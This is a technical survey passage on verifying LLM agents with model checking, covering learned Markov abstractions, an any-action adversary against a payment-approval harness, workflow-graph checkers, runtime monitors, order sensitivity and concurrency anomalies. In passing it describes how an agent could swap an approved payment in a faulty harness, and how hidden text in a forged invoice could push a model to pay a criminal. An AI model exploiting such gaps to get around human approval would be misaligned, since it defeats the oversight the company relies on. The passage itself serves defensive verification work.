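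The program scores each question by its information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action. Suppose the agent's next action was to read a file in 50 of 100 recorded moments and to write one in the other 50, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The question "Has the agent written a file yet?" might split these moments into one group with 40 reads and 10 writes and another with 10 reads and 40 writes. The uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. If the answer always determined the next action, the gain would be 1 bit. The program picks the question with the highest gain, repeats the procedure within each group, and stops when no question has a large enough gain. Each final group becomes an abstract state.

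The logs already record which tool the agent called next, so nobody has to label runs as good or bad. But predicates that predict the next tool may not predict harm. An agent that has read a malicious instruction may make the same calls as any other agent until the call that leaks a password.

TriCEGAR is designed to refine its groups similarly to CEGAR. Suppose some runs go from state A to state B and succeed, while others go from state D to B and fail. The model then contains a path from A through B to failure, although no run took it. If the model checker returns such a path as a counterexample, TriCEGAR looks for it in the logged runs. If a step has no support in the log, TriCEGAR splits the group where the path departs from the recorded behavior.

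CEGAR replays a counterexample in the original system, whereas TriCEGAR can only check whether the path has been recorded. A path that leads to a real failure but has not yet occurred would look spurious, and the refinement might remove it from the model. Koohestani and colleagues have designed this refinement loop but not yet implemented it.

The researchers did test the rest of the program on simple file operations, with 1,000 randomly generated normal runs and 1,000 runs with injected anomalies. The program flags runs that are much less probable under the model than other runs of the same length. It compares only runs of equal length because each additional step lowers a run's probability. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with unusual proportions of reading and writing. Checking the proportions also produced many false alarms, which the researchers think came from groups that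 were too broad. They do not report the error rates.

Other projects group the steps differently. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort the agent's actions and their outputs into categories, and a learning algorithm then builds a probabilistic model from those categories. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from eight datasets of agent runs and uses them to predict next steps, predict failures, and stop runs early. These results suggest that agent behavior is regular enough for small models to be useful.

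### Steps that no run contains

A learned model can be useful and still miss a serious fault, because it contains only the steps that occurred in recorded runs or that smoothing added. A classical abstraction, by contrast, is sound because it keeps every step the system can take.

If an agent deletes a customer database in one run out of 1,000, there is a 97 percent chance that 30 recorded runs contain no deletion. With 1,000 runs, the chance is still 37 percent. TriCEGAR treats transitions that never occurred as absent, so its model would give an unrecorded deletion zero probability. Smoothing would give a possible transition some probability, but the number would depend on the smoothing constant and how often the runs visited the state, not on how likely the deletion is.

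Abstraction can remain sound for probabilistic systems if someone supplies the complete model. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca, 2014) starts from a known Markov decision process and requires, among other conditions, that the abstraction can match every step of the original. It covers only whether an event has probability 1 or a probability above zero. The answers depend on which steps exist, so small errors in the probabilities do not matter. A model learned from runs can estimate the probability of common steps well, but it cannot establish that a missing step is impossible.

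### When merged histories have different futures

Merging histories can give wrong answers even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent risk of failure at every step in half of its runs and a 60 percent risk in the other half, perhaps because those runs contain a misleading document. The predicates do not record whether a run contains the document, so the model merges the two kinds of history and uses the average risk of 35 percent.

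The merged chain predicts that a run survives three steps with probability 0.65³, or 27.5 percent. The true figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.4³, which is 39.7 percent. Over ten steps, the chain predicts 1.3 percent and the true figure is 17.4 percent. The chain is wrong because it applies the same average risk at every step, while a run that has survived several steps probably belongs to the safer half.

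In this example, the chain underestimates the average chance of survival. But it greatly overestimates the chance for runs with the misleading document, which most need a warning and have only a 6.4 percent chance of surviving three steps. The chain can also overestimate the average. If each run alternates between the two risks, with half starting on each, the true chance of surviving two steps is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent, while the merged chain predicts 0.65², or 42 percent.

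Merging is exact if all states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each block. This condition is called lumpability. For any two states s and s′ in the same block, and for every block B, it requires:

Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums are over all states t in B

If this holds, knowing the system's exact state within a block does not help predict the next block. The blocks then form a Markov chain, and the merged model gives the correct probability for every sequence of blocks. The model can be used to answer questions about safety only if no block contains both safe and unsafe states.

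The lock satisfies this condition when we group its states by symmetry and each possible step is equally likely. With two processes, WI and IW belong to the same block. From either state, the waiting process enters or the idle process starts to wait, each with probability 1/2, so both states have the same probabilities of moving to each block. The agent in the example above fails the condition because some of its merged histories lead to failure with probability 0.1 and others with probability 0.6.

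Agent histories are unlikely to satisfy lumpability exactly, and small differences can accumulate. For example, if a model puts the risk of failure at zero when the true risk is 1 percent per step, it is off by only one percentage point at each step. Over 50 steps, however, it predicts that the agent will always survive, when the true survival rate is about 60 percent.

One remedy is to add a predicate that separates the histories, such as whether the agent has read the document. If nobody knows what separates them, a hidden Markov model can treat the groups as observations and estimate an unseen state behind them. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) mentions such models as an alternative to its own finite model of an agent. In the example with constant risks, a hidden Markov model could estimate a 92 percent chance that a run that has survived three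 steps belongs to the safer half.

### Testing whether a Markov chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from agent runs and tests whether the chain fits. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool and any error code, groups similar steps, and estimates the transition probabilities with smoothing. Each run ends in success or failure. The program then applies two tests:

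- The first compares the chain with one in which the next state may depend on the last two states. The larger model always fits the recorded runs at least as well, so the test, called the Akaike information criterion (AIC), penalizes each model for the number of probabilities it has to estimate. With five intermediate states, the simple chain has 30 free probabilities and the larger one up to 150. The larger model wins only if it improves the fit by more than the added penalty.
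- The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. It rejects the chain if a difference that large would occur by chance no more than 5 percent of the time.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. It accepted the chain for all 30 collections of 300 runs generated by a simple Markov chain. In 15 other collections, the next state also depended on the state before the current one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not detect this dependence, but AIC rejected the simple chain every time. A model can therefore predict how long runs take without capturing how they depend on the past. The AIC test checks only one state further back, so it could miss the effect of a document that the agent read 20 steps earlier.

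TraceToChain was also tested on seven collections of 400 runs that imitated different agent designs. It learned from 200 runs in each collection and predicted the other 200. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. However, Markov chains had generated all of these runs, so the experiment shows only that the program can recover a chain where one exists. The paper leaves tests on recorded runs of real agents to future work, because such tests need consistent descriptions of the individual steps.

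Repeated attempts offer a simpler check. If an agent's average success rate is R and its attempts are independent with the same chance of success, it should succeed k times in a row with probability R^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the true probability is higher than R^k if the chance of success varies with a condition the attempts share, such as task difficulty. For the same reason as in the merging example, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on half its tasks and 40 percent on the other half has a 39.7 percent chance of three successes in a row, rather than 27.5 percent.

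METR's results suggest that real agents can vary even more. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the longer tasks and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, its average success rate would be 50 percent. A model that ignored the differences between tasks would put the chance of three successes in a row on the same task at 12.5 percent, but the true figure would be 37.5 percent.

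## Can one check everything an agent might do?

A model learned from recorded runs can miss a dangerous step because no run contained it. A checker can avoid this by replacing the language model with a component that may take any action its interface allows, at any time and in any order. This any-action agent has no memory and no probabilities. The checker searches every way this agent could interact with the harness, workflow or protocol around it.

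The any-action agent can do anything a real model can do through the interface. Replacing the model with this agent is therefore a sound abstraction, so if no sequence of actions leads to a violation, no model can cause one.

### A payment that needs approval

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices, but a person must approve each payment. The harness can store one proposed payment and is always in one of three phases: empty, pending or approved. The agent can send two requests, "propose" (with an amount and a recipient) and "pay". The harness follows these rules:

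1. "Propose" works only in the empty phase. The harness stores the payment, shows it to the person and moves to pending.
2. In the pending phase, the person either approves the stored payment, which moves the harness to approved, or rejects it, which moves the harness back to empty.
3. "Pay" works only in the approved phase. The harness transfers the stored amount to the stored recipient and moves back to empty.

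The harness refuses all other requests. It must never make a payment that the person has not approved.

The proof uses the inductive invariant that, in the approved phase, the stored payment is the one the person approved. Only an approval leads to this phase, and no request can change the stored payment between when the person sees it and when the harness pays it. Since each payment empties the store, one approval never covers two payments.

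This holds for every model, every prompt and runs of any length, even if hidden text in an invoice has made the model act against the company. Unlike a real model, the any-action agent can do the same things after every history, so the checker can merge all histories that leave the harness in the same phase, which reduces them to three states.

In a faulty version of the harness, "propose" also works in the other two phases and overwrites the stored payment without changing the phase. The checker now has to record whether the stored payment is still the approved one, and it finds this counterexample:

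1. The agent proposes to pay €100 to a supplier.
2. The person approves.
3. The agent proposes to pay €100,000 to someone else.
4. The agent sends "pay", and the harness transfers €100,000.

A well-behaved model would probably never do this, so tests could easily miss the error. The faulty harness also lets the agent replace the payment after the person has read it but before they click "approve". The checker can find this second error only if the description treats reading and approving as separate steps, which this one does not.

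The proof also assumes that the agent cannot make payments any other way, such as through a command line with access to the bank, and cannot send the approval itself.

A proof can treat other sources of uncertainty the way it treats the model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an "oracle trace", a sequence that supplies the next answer each time the system consults something outside itself. The sequence contains the model's outputs, random numbers, human decisions, clock times and the order in which agents take their turns. A proof that holds for all oracle traces therefore covers all these sources of uncertainty.

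### False alarms and the content of messages

The any-action agent can also do things a real model would never do. Suppose the company adds a requirement that the harness never pay an invoice twice. The harness keeps no record of paid invoices, so the checker reports a path on which the agent proposes the same payment twice and the person approves it both times. A careful model and a careful person might never let this happen.

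Replaying this path with the real model cannot show that it is spurious, because even a thousand runs without a double payment would not prove that a double payment is impossible. Changing the harness is more reliable. A harness that stores the numbers of paid invoices and refuses to accept them again prevents the violation whichever model is used.

A requirement that something good eventually happens will usually fail, because the any-action agent may never send the necessary request. Yet even a harness that refuses every request would meet the requirement about approval. The method can therefore show that an agent stays within certain limits, but not that it is useful.

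The payment proof also does not cover what messages mean. A forged invoice may lead the model to propose a payment to a criminal and to describe the recipient as a regular supplier. If the person believes this and approves, the harness has still followed all its rules. The company could add a rule that recipients must be on a list of known suppliers, which a program can easily check, but it has no comparable rule for deciding whether an explanation is honest.

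### Checking workflow graphs

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) applies this approach to the orchestration layer, the software that decides which part of an agent system runs next. It represents this layer as a finite-state machine and treats the language model inside it as a nondeterministic oracle, a component whose answers the checker does not predict. A model checker then tests whether the state machine meets requirements written in linear temporal logic. According to Dantas and colleagues, memory, tool calls, skills and the points at which a person must be involved each have separate requirements, so developers can change and recheck one group at a time.

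*AgentVerify* has not been peer-reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues put it in a group of studies with a high risk of bias. Typical weaknesses in this group are testing in only one domain and claiming effectiveness without giving numbers. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes Fang's method as better suited to checking complex workflows than its own method, which classifies errors in recorded runs.

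*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for agents whose developers describe the workflow as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and the edges show which step may come next. The tool extracts this graph automatically from programs written with four common frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. For an email workflow with eight nodes, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues estimate that writing an equivalent model by hand for the model checker SPIN would take about 60 lines of code.

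Agentproof runs six structural checks, which find unreachable exits, steps with no path to an exit, steps with no successor, branches with no condition, tool steps with no named tool, and workflows with no human review.

The last check is weak, because a review anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter version deletes all human steps and searches what remains. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, some path reaches it without a review. This would find a shortcut for urgent invoices that bypasses the approval step. But it requires only one review on each path, so if a workflow returns to the payment step, the first approval is enough for all later payments.

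For rules about the order of steps, Agentproof translates each rule into a small automaton and searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. It follows every branch without using the branch's condition, which can cause false alarms. Suppose one branch sends payments over €1,000 to a reviewer, and a later branch sends them to a special transfer tool. The search includes an impossible path on which the same payment is at most €1,000 at the first branch and over €1,000 at the second, so Agentproof reports that a large payment can avoid the review. It could rule out this path if it used the branch conditions and tracked a predicate for whether the amount exceeds €1,000. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often such false alarms occur.

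They tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote to include typical errors. Five had structural defects. In one, the agents took turns forever and could never reach the exit. Ten had no human review, but the team classifies one of these as a false alarm because the task was too harmless to need it. The reported precision of 75 percent, which leaves out arguable cases, implies that only three of the ten were clear defects and six were arguable. Since the team chose the errors, the results show what the tool can detect but not how common such errors are.

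The team also generated ten random runs of each workflow. In one workflow, the graph search found a path on which an email draft was never reviewed, and all ten runs missed it.

The structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for a graph with 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds for one with 5,000. These times exclude checks of the rules about order, for which the largest search in the tests covered 24 pairs. The 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each, so speed was never a problem.

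A wrong graph can make any of these results worthless. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human review step by looking for a word like "human" in its name. A review step whose name lacks such a word causes a false alarm. The tool could also mistake a model call named "humanize_text" for a human review and accept a path that no person checks.

### Graphs that the agent creates while running

Agentproof needs the whole graph before the run begins. Dantas and colleagues point out that most deployed agents plan as they work, based on what they find. Xavier and colleagues propose checking the graph again after every change. This should be practical, since even the check of 5,000 nodes takes far less time than a typical model call. However, the new check must begin at the current step and take into account what has already happened, such as an approval the agent has received or a payment it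 has made. A search from the start of the graph would leave these out.

Another proposal in the survey is to check plan templates in advance and let the agent fill in only the details. The proof for a template then covers every plan made from it, but the agent cannot do anything that has no template.

If an agent can choose any tool at any time, its workflow graph has an edge from the model to every tool and rules out almost nothing. The harness must then include the rules, as in the payment example, or a monitor must enforce them. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a language for such rules. A program checks the run so far against the rules before each tool call and can block the call, so the program needs no graph.

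This is enough for a rule like "no payment before approval", because the monitor can block the payment. It works less well for a rule that requires a later action. One of Agentproof's example policies requires an agent that retrieves personal data to anonymize it within three steps. A monitor allows the retrieval, because the agent can still comply. If the agent does not, the monitor can block other actions, but it cannot make the model anonymize the data. Before anyone uses the agent, a search of a fixed workflow graph can find a path that breaks this rule.

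### Limiting a skill to its declared capabilities

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Its manifest declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or accessing the network. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities its manifest declares.

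Metere treats the scripts and the language model separately. The scripts are ordinary programs, so static analysis can compute a set that contains every effect they could have. Metere assumes the model is an adversary that may attempt any tool call. A program between the model and its tools assigns each call to a declared capability or rejects it.

With d declared capabilities, each call therefore has d+1 possible results, and there are (d+1)^K possible sequences of K calls. For ten capabilities and eight calls, that is 11^8, or about 214 million. An SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to numbers and other kinds of data, uses bounded model checking to search these sequences for a violation. Metere chooses K so that the search covers every violation that fits within the runtime's transaction buffer, but the guarantee does not extend beyond K calls.

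Raising the bound to 50 calls would give about 1.2 × 10^52 sequences. But if the runtime's decisions depend only on a few stored facts, a search with a visited set can merge most of these sequences and prove the requirement for runs of any length, as it did for the payment harness.

Metere's requirement covers which capabilities a skill uses, but not how it combines them. A skill allowed to read files and access the network could read a password and send it to a stranger without using an undeclared capability. The paper's software includes 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill, which shows that the parts work together but not how well they handle skills in general.

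### Repairing a protocol from its counterexamples

Counterexamples can also help repair the rules for coordinating several agents. Suppose two agents each need both a contract file and a budget file, and only one agent may hold each file at a time. If agent 1 takes the contract and agent 2 takes the budget, each waits forever for the other.

A model checker prints these steps. A developer or a language model uses them to change the protocol, for example by requiring every agent to take the contract first, and the checker searches the new version. The process repeats until the checker finds no violation. As with suggested invariants, a poor repair only wastes time, provided the requirement stays the same.

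The harness must then enforce the new protocol. If the rules appear only in the agents' prompts, a model may break them, and the proof no longer applies.

### Errors in the requirements

A perfect search is of no use if the formula does not express what people meant. Agentproof's example policies include one called "deploy approval", for installing new software:

deploy → F approve

The formula requires an approval after the deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval later passes. Agentproof's automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval also passes. The intended rule is hard to express because the policy language has no operator for past events. The stricter check for human reviews comes closer to that rule.

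Language models make errors like this when they translate requirements into formal languages. In the PDDL study that Dantas and colleagues cite, only about a quarter to a third of the translations had the right meaning, although 96.1 percent of those by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had valid syntax. A syntax check would have missed most of the errors.

A 2023 study of translation into linear temporal logic found that 44.4 percent of formulas were correct without human help and 86.11 percent when people could resolve ambiguities. The two studies used different tests, so we cannot conclude that temporal logic is easier. At 86.11 percent, the chance of translating ten requirements correctly is only 22 percent if errors are independent.

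These studies used older models, and newer ones may do much better. Dantas and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which GPT-5 translated plans and their requirements into input for a model checker. The system judged whether each plan met its requirements, with an F1 score of 96.3 percent. Both missed cases and false alarms lower this score. But nobody checked whether the translations had the right meaning, and a wrong translation can give the right verdict by chance.

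*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for translation errors by having a language model twice formalize the same part of a procedural manual, such as one for buying computer equipment. For each task, the language model writes a set of checks on the sequence of tool calls. Independently, it writes a world model, a transition system that describes which sequences the manual allows. An SMT solver then compares the two for sequences up to a fixed length.

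Suppose the manual requires an employee to check the inventory before sending someone to fetch a monitor from the warehouse. The checks require both calls but accept them in any order, while the world model requires the right order. The solver finds that fetching the monitor and then checking the inventory passes the checks but violates the world model. This suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model too strict. The solver also looks for sequences that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict or the world model too permissive. A repair procedure uses these examples to revise the checks or the world model, and a person steps in only if the procedure fails.

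This method produced 285 test tasks in six domains, some based on manuals of more than 50 pages. The tasks measure how well agents follow procedures, but they do not prove that any agent always will. The comparison also misses errors that both descriptions share. If a sentence in the manual is ambiguous, the language model may misread it the same way both times, and the solver will find no difference.

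### Making assumptions about the model

The any-action agent produces false alarms because the checker assumes nothing about the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by querying the language model for its action in every state it can reach. The paper starts from a complete description of the environment, adds only the steps that follow from the language model's answers, and passes the result to the model checker Storm.

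The result is exact only for a model that receives the current state and no history, and that always gives the same answer to the same question. Fixing the seed of the random number generator made the answers repeatable. A different seed, prompt or model requires a new check, but the proof for the payment harness remains valid.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption to the any-action agent, that the model can do each step correctly. It describes what must be true before each step of a workflow and what should be true afterwards, then uses the proof language Lean to check that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In a payment workflow, this would reveal that the payment step uses an account number no earlier step has looked up. The check gives no protection against a model that makes mistakes, but it addresses whether the workflow can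 succeed at all, which the any-action agent leaves open.

Workflows that passed this check did 11.94 percent better on average than those that failed it, in tests with five language models on 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about research papers. This does not prove that the defects caused the difference, because a workflow with an inconsistent description may also be worse in other ways.

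### Short plans and weak evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agent plans. The verification systems in these studies handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies demonstrates model checking on long tasks, such as repairing a large program, which can take hundreds of actions.

The survey attributes this to the number of states growing exponentially with plan length. Longer plans don't always cause this growth. A finished plan with n actions passes through only n+1 states, and the payment harness has three states however long the agent runs. The growth comes from alternative histories that a checker cannot merge. Checking the harness instead of the plan avoids the problem, but only for requirements that the harness can enforce.

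The survey also grades the evidence for nine central claims using GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven receive the lowest grade, which means larger studies would probably find substantially different numbers. They include the claim that checking workflow graphs finds structural defects in under a second, which rests only on the 18 workflows from Xavier and colleagues. The other two claims receive the second-highest grade.

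One person selected the survey's studies. When three of the researchers later repeated the search, they found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed, ten of which already existed when the original search was done in May 2026. The limit of 30 actions therefore describes the studies in the survey, and other systems may have gone further.

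## Does the order of an agent's steps matter?

When different orders of events lead to the same state, partial-order reduction avoids checking them all. With a single agent, two tool calls may leave the files the same in either order, but the order also appears in the model's context and may change what the model does next. The method fits better when several agents work at once, each with its own context.

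### Two files in either order

Suppose an agent reads a price list and the minutes of a meeting before writing an offer for a customer. Reading changes neither file, and each read returns the same text whichever comes first. The two reads are therefore independent at the level of the tools.

As with the commands to the lock's processes, however, the context records the order:

```
                  start
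                 /     \
           prices       minutes
             |             |
   prices, minutes     minutes, prices
```

The two paths end in different states, so the diamond from the classical definition does not close. The model computes its probabilities from the context, and these can change when the order does. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) explains that reordering a text moves its tokens to other positions, which alters how strongly they influence each other. For example, the agent might write the offer immediately with probability 70 percent after one order and 60 percent after the other, and otherwise look for more files. A checker that explored only one order would get the probabilities after the other order wrong. If the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens, the checker could also miss an action that is possible only after the other order.

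If the any-action agent replaces the model, classical reduction is exact again, but it says nothing about probabilities.

### How strongly order affects models

In the best-known experiment on how to arrange a task, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 tasks into pieces (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). A word problem about making snowballs, for example, became five messages, with the number made per hour in one and the number that melt in another. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, the average score was 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole task at once.

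Models kept 95.1 percent of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. But the experiment changed more than the order, because the models also had to reply before they had all the information. They often guessed the missing details and then relied on their guesses.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.164 for Grok 4.5. The team then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced a single earlier reply from the model at a time with the word "Acknowledged". On average, 57.6 percent of these replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5 percent improved it and 10.8 percent made it worse. Many differences between histories therefore have no effect on the result, but the recency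 of a reply did not predict whether replacing it would change the score.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested reordering alone by giving 18 models the same questions and evidence in six orders. The table shows how often a model's answer changed at least once.

| Model | Text passages reordered | Ranked documents reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
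| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Average of all 18 models | 41% | 26% |

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same input. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11 percent of cases when given the same order six times and in 20 percent when the order varied. The order of the tool descriptions in a prompt had no reliable effect when the request made clear which tool was needed. However, *ChronosAttack* (2026) found that reordering identical tool results can change a current model's final decision.

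The experiment closest to the two-file example is in *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026). In simulated customer service, an agent received a list of a customer's orders or flight reservations and could open them in any sequence. The researchers then reversed the list and changed nothing else. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the top order first in 96.7 percent of runs with the original list, but never opened that order first when it was at the bottom. Across three models and two kinds of task, the reversal lowered the share of runs starting with the original top record by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. When a written plan named the record to open first, the models almost always followed it in either list order.

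Such a large change in the next action may still be harmless, because an agent that opens both records in either order ends up with the same information. Li, Ning and Kong compared plans that said what to look up first with no plan at all, in 1,080 complete runs. The success rate differed by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. For the customer service tasks, the results were too uncertain to show whether the plans had an effect.

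### Nearly independent steps

Perhaps a checker could treat two steps as independent if their order makes only a small difference. The definition below adapts the classical one and is an analysis, not an established method. After a history h, steps a and b are ε-independent if:

1. Both orders give the same tool results and leave the environment in the same state.
2. However the run continues, the probabilities of the agent's next action differ by at most ε between the two orders.

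To measure the difference, we take the set of actions A whose probability changes most. If w stands for everything that has happened since the two steps, the second condition is:

|P(A | h, a, b, w) − P(A | h, b, a, w)| ≤ ε for every A and w

If the agent above can only write the offer or look for more files, the difference at its next step is 0.1, so ε must be at least 0.1.

Small differences can add up over the rest of the run. We can pair two runs, one for each order, and match their random choices so that, as long as the runs have agreed so far, they take the same next action with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they diverge within H steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is at most H·ε. The probability of a violation therefore changes by at most H·ε, if the requirement does not depend on the order of a and b. With ε = 0.001 and 50 further steps, the change is at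 most 5 percentage points.

Each additional swap can add the same amount again, so after m swaps the limit is:

m · H · ε

Reversing the order of ten reads takes 45 swaps of adjacent reads. With the numbers above, the limit exceeds 100 percent and so gives no information. To keep the limit at one percentage point, ε would have to be at most 1/225,000.

The true error may be far smaller, because the effects of different swaps can cancel out and runs that diverge can still end in the same result, but a checker cannot rely on this. The orders also no longer form equivalence classes. If the first order is within ε of the second and the second is within ε of the third, the first and third may still differ by as much as 2ε. The checker must therefore account for the accumulated error when it uses one order to represent a group of them.

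The harness can sometimes make two reads exactly independent. If the agent requests both files in a single step, the harness can always return them in alphabetical order, so the context is the same whichever file arrives first. Reordering the files is not enough if the agent writes a message between the two reads, because the harness would also have to rewrite that message. Replacing a model's earlier messages can make its later work better or worse.

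### Several agents at once

Suppose one agent reads the price list while another reads the minutes. Neither agent's context includes what the other did, so both orders lead to the same two contexts and the same files. The steps are therefore independent in the classical sense, no matter how sensitive the models are to order. This holds only if the tool results don't reveal the order, for example through timestamps.

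If two agents take six steps each, their steps can interleave in 924 ways. If each agent writes to a shared file once and otherwise uses only its own data, these interleavings fall into two equivalence classes, one for each order of the writes. This reduces the number of interleavings to check, but not the number of choices the models can make. With ten possible actions per step, the two agents still have 10^12 combinations of actions, and a checker would have to consider the interleavings for each.

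Order matters when agents read each other's answers. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes four agents, including a regulator and a consumer advocate, that respond one after another to the same case. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, approval rates ranged from 36.4 to 97.8 percent across the 24 possible orders. Order also affected the results with a much larger Llama model.

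### Message sequence charts

Engineers have long drawn communication between programs as message sequence charts. Each participant is a vertical line and each message is an arrow from one line to another. Two rules determine the order of events:

1. Events on the same line happen from top to bottom.
2. Sending a message comes before receiving it.

If no chain of these rules connects two events, they can happen in either order. The chart therefore represents a partial order, and one chart covers every sequence of events consistent with it.

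In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) use message sequence charts to define workflows. In their first example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then to an executor. The reviewer receives the plan, comments on it and sends the comments to an orchestrator. The executor receives the plan, carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. Once the planner has sent both messages, the reviewer's three steps and the executor's three steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the same chart covers them all.

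In this chart, no chain leads from the review to the execution, so the executor may carry out the plan before the reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues intended this, because the review affects only the final summary. If a person must approve the plan first, the workflow must wait for the approval before sending the plan to the executor.

Their software, ZipperGen, turns the workflow into a separate program for each participant. This requires some extra messages. For example, the planner may decide that no review is necessary, but the orchestrator cannot observe this decision and might wait forever for comments. ZipperGen therefore makes the planner tell the orchestrator which branch it chose.

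The researchers proved two results and checked the proofs with Lean:

- Every complete run of the workflow corresponds to a complete run of the separate programs, and vice versa, if we ignore the extra messages.
- The separate programs cannot deadlock, because every partial run can be extended to a complete one.

Both results hold whatever the models write, because the proofs treat model calls, tool calls and human decisions as steps with unknown outcomes. The proofs do not show that every call returns or that every loop ends. Agents could still block each other if they obtained the contract and budget files from the earlier example through tool calls that wait for a file to become available.

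A correctly coordinated workflow can still compute the wrong answer. In a small test, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, wrote ten workflows that split an arithmetic calculation among three agents. ZipperGen accepted all ten on the first attempt and ran them without difficulty, but four gave the wrong number because the model had misapplied a rule about division by zero.

### Acting on outdated data

Agents that share data can interfere with each other even if every message arrives. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Sajjad Khan divides an agent's operation into three phases: reading shared data, generating a response and writing the result. Generation can take seconds or minutes, and other agents may change the data in the meantime.

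Suppose an agent that books flights reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it is writing the request, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June. Khan calls this stale generation, which occurs when another agent writes a value between the first agent's read and its write that differs from the value the first agent read. The faulty lock fails for the same reason, since a process acts on a check that is no longer valid.

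He formally defines three other anomalies:

- **Phantom tool:** an agent decides to use a tool that disappears before the agent calls it.
- **Causal cascade:** an operation remains in force although it relied on the result of another operation that the system has since cancelled.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** the effects of an operation occur in a different order from the one the agent intended.

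The model checker TLC found an example of each with at most two agents and four operations. These examples also exist in larger systems, because the additional agents can stay idle. However, a larger system might have an anomaly even if a small one has none.

The anomalies also occur in existing software. Khan reproduced an error in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another. He also found tool-effect reordering in a component of LangGraph.

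Databases offer two standard remedies for stale generation. The system can lock the data while an agent is using it, or check before each write whether the data has changed and make the agent start again if it has. Khan proved that his implementations of both prevent stale generation. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before each write used about 8 percent more tokens on one type of task and showed no clear increase on the others.

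The outdated value often makes no difference. Khan found that having the current value would change anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of an agent's decisions, depending on the agent's role. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore has the language model judge whether a change matters. The model can ignore a minor change, such as a line another agent added to a log file. If the change matters, the model repeats only the steps that relied on the old value. This saves work, but the model may dismiss a change that does matter.

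## What can sampled or bounded runs establish about an agent?

If a system has too many states to search exhaustively, a checker can still run it at random and count the violations, or search as many states as memory allows. These methods can miss errors, so they are not sound, but some of them quantify the chance of missing one.

### Counting failures in random runs

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to violate a requirement within a fixed number of steps:

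1. Run the system, making each random choice according to its probability.
2. Check whether this run violates the requirement.
3. Repeat this n times, independently, and compute the fraction of runs with a violation.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this fraction is within ε of the true probability if:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many.

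The formula does not include the number of states, so an agent with 10^1,000,000 possible contexts needs no more runs than the two-process lock. The method also works when an agent's histories never reach the same state, because it does not merge histories.

The method needs probabilities. A language model provides them, but for the lock we have to assume them. If each step of the faulty lock picks either process with probability 1/2, each of the 12 six-step counterexamples has probability 1/64, so a six-step run finds the error with probability 3/16. The chance that twenty such runs all miss it is less than 2 percent. A real scheduler may let one process run for thousands of steps before switching, which could make the error far rarer.

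Finding rare failures by sampling takes many runs. If a failure has probability p per run, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To see it at least once with 95 percent probability, we need about 3/p runs. The last column assumes 1,000 agent runs a day, roughly the pace of METR's evaluations when nothing goes wrong.

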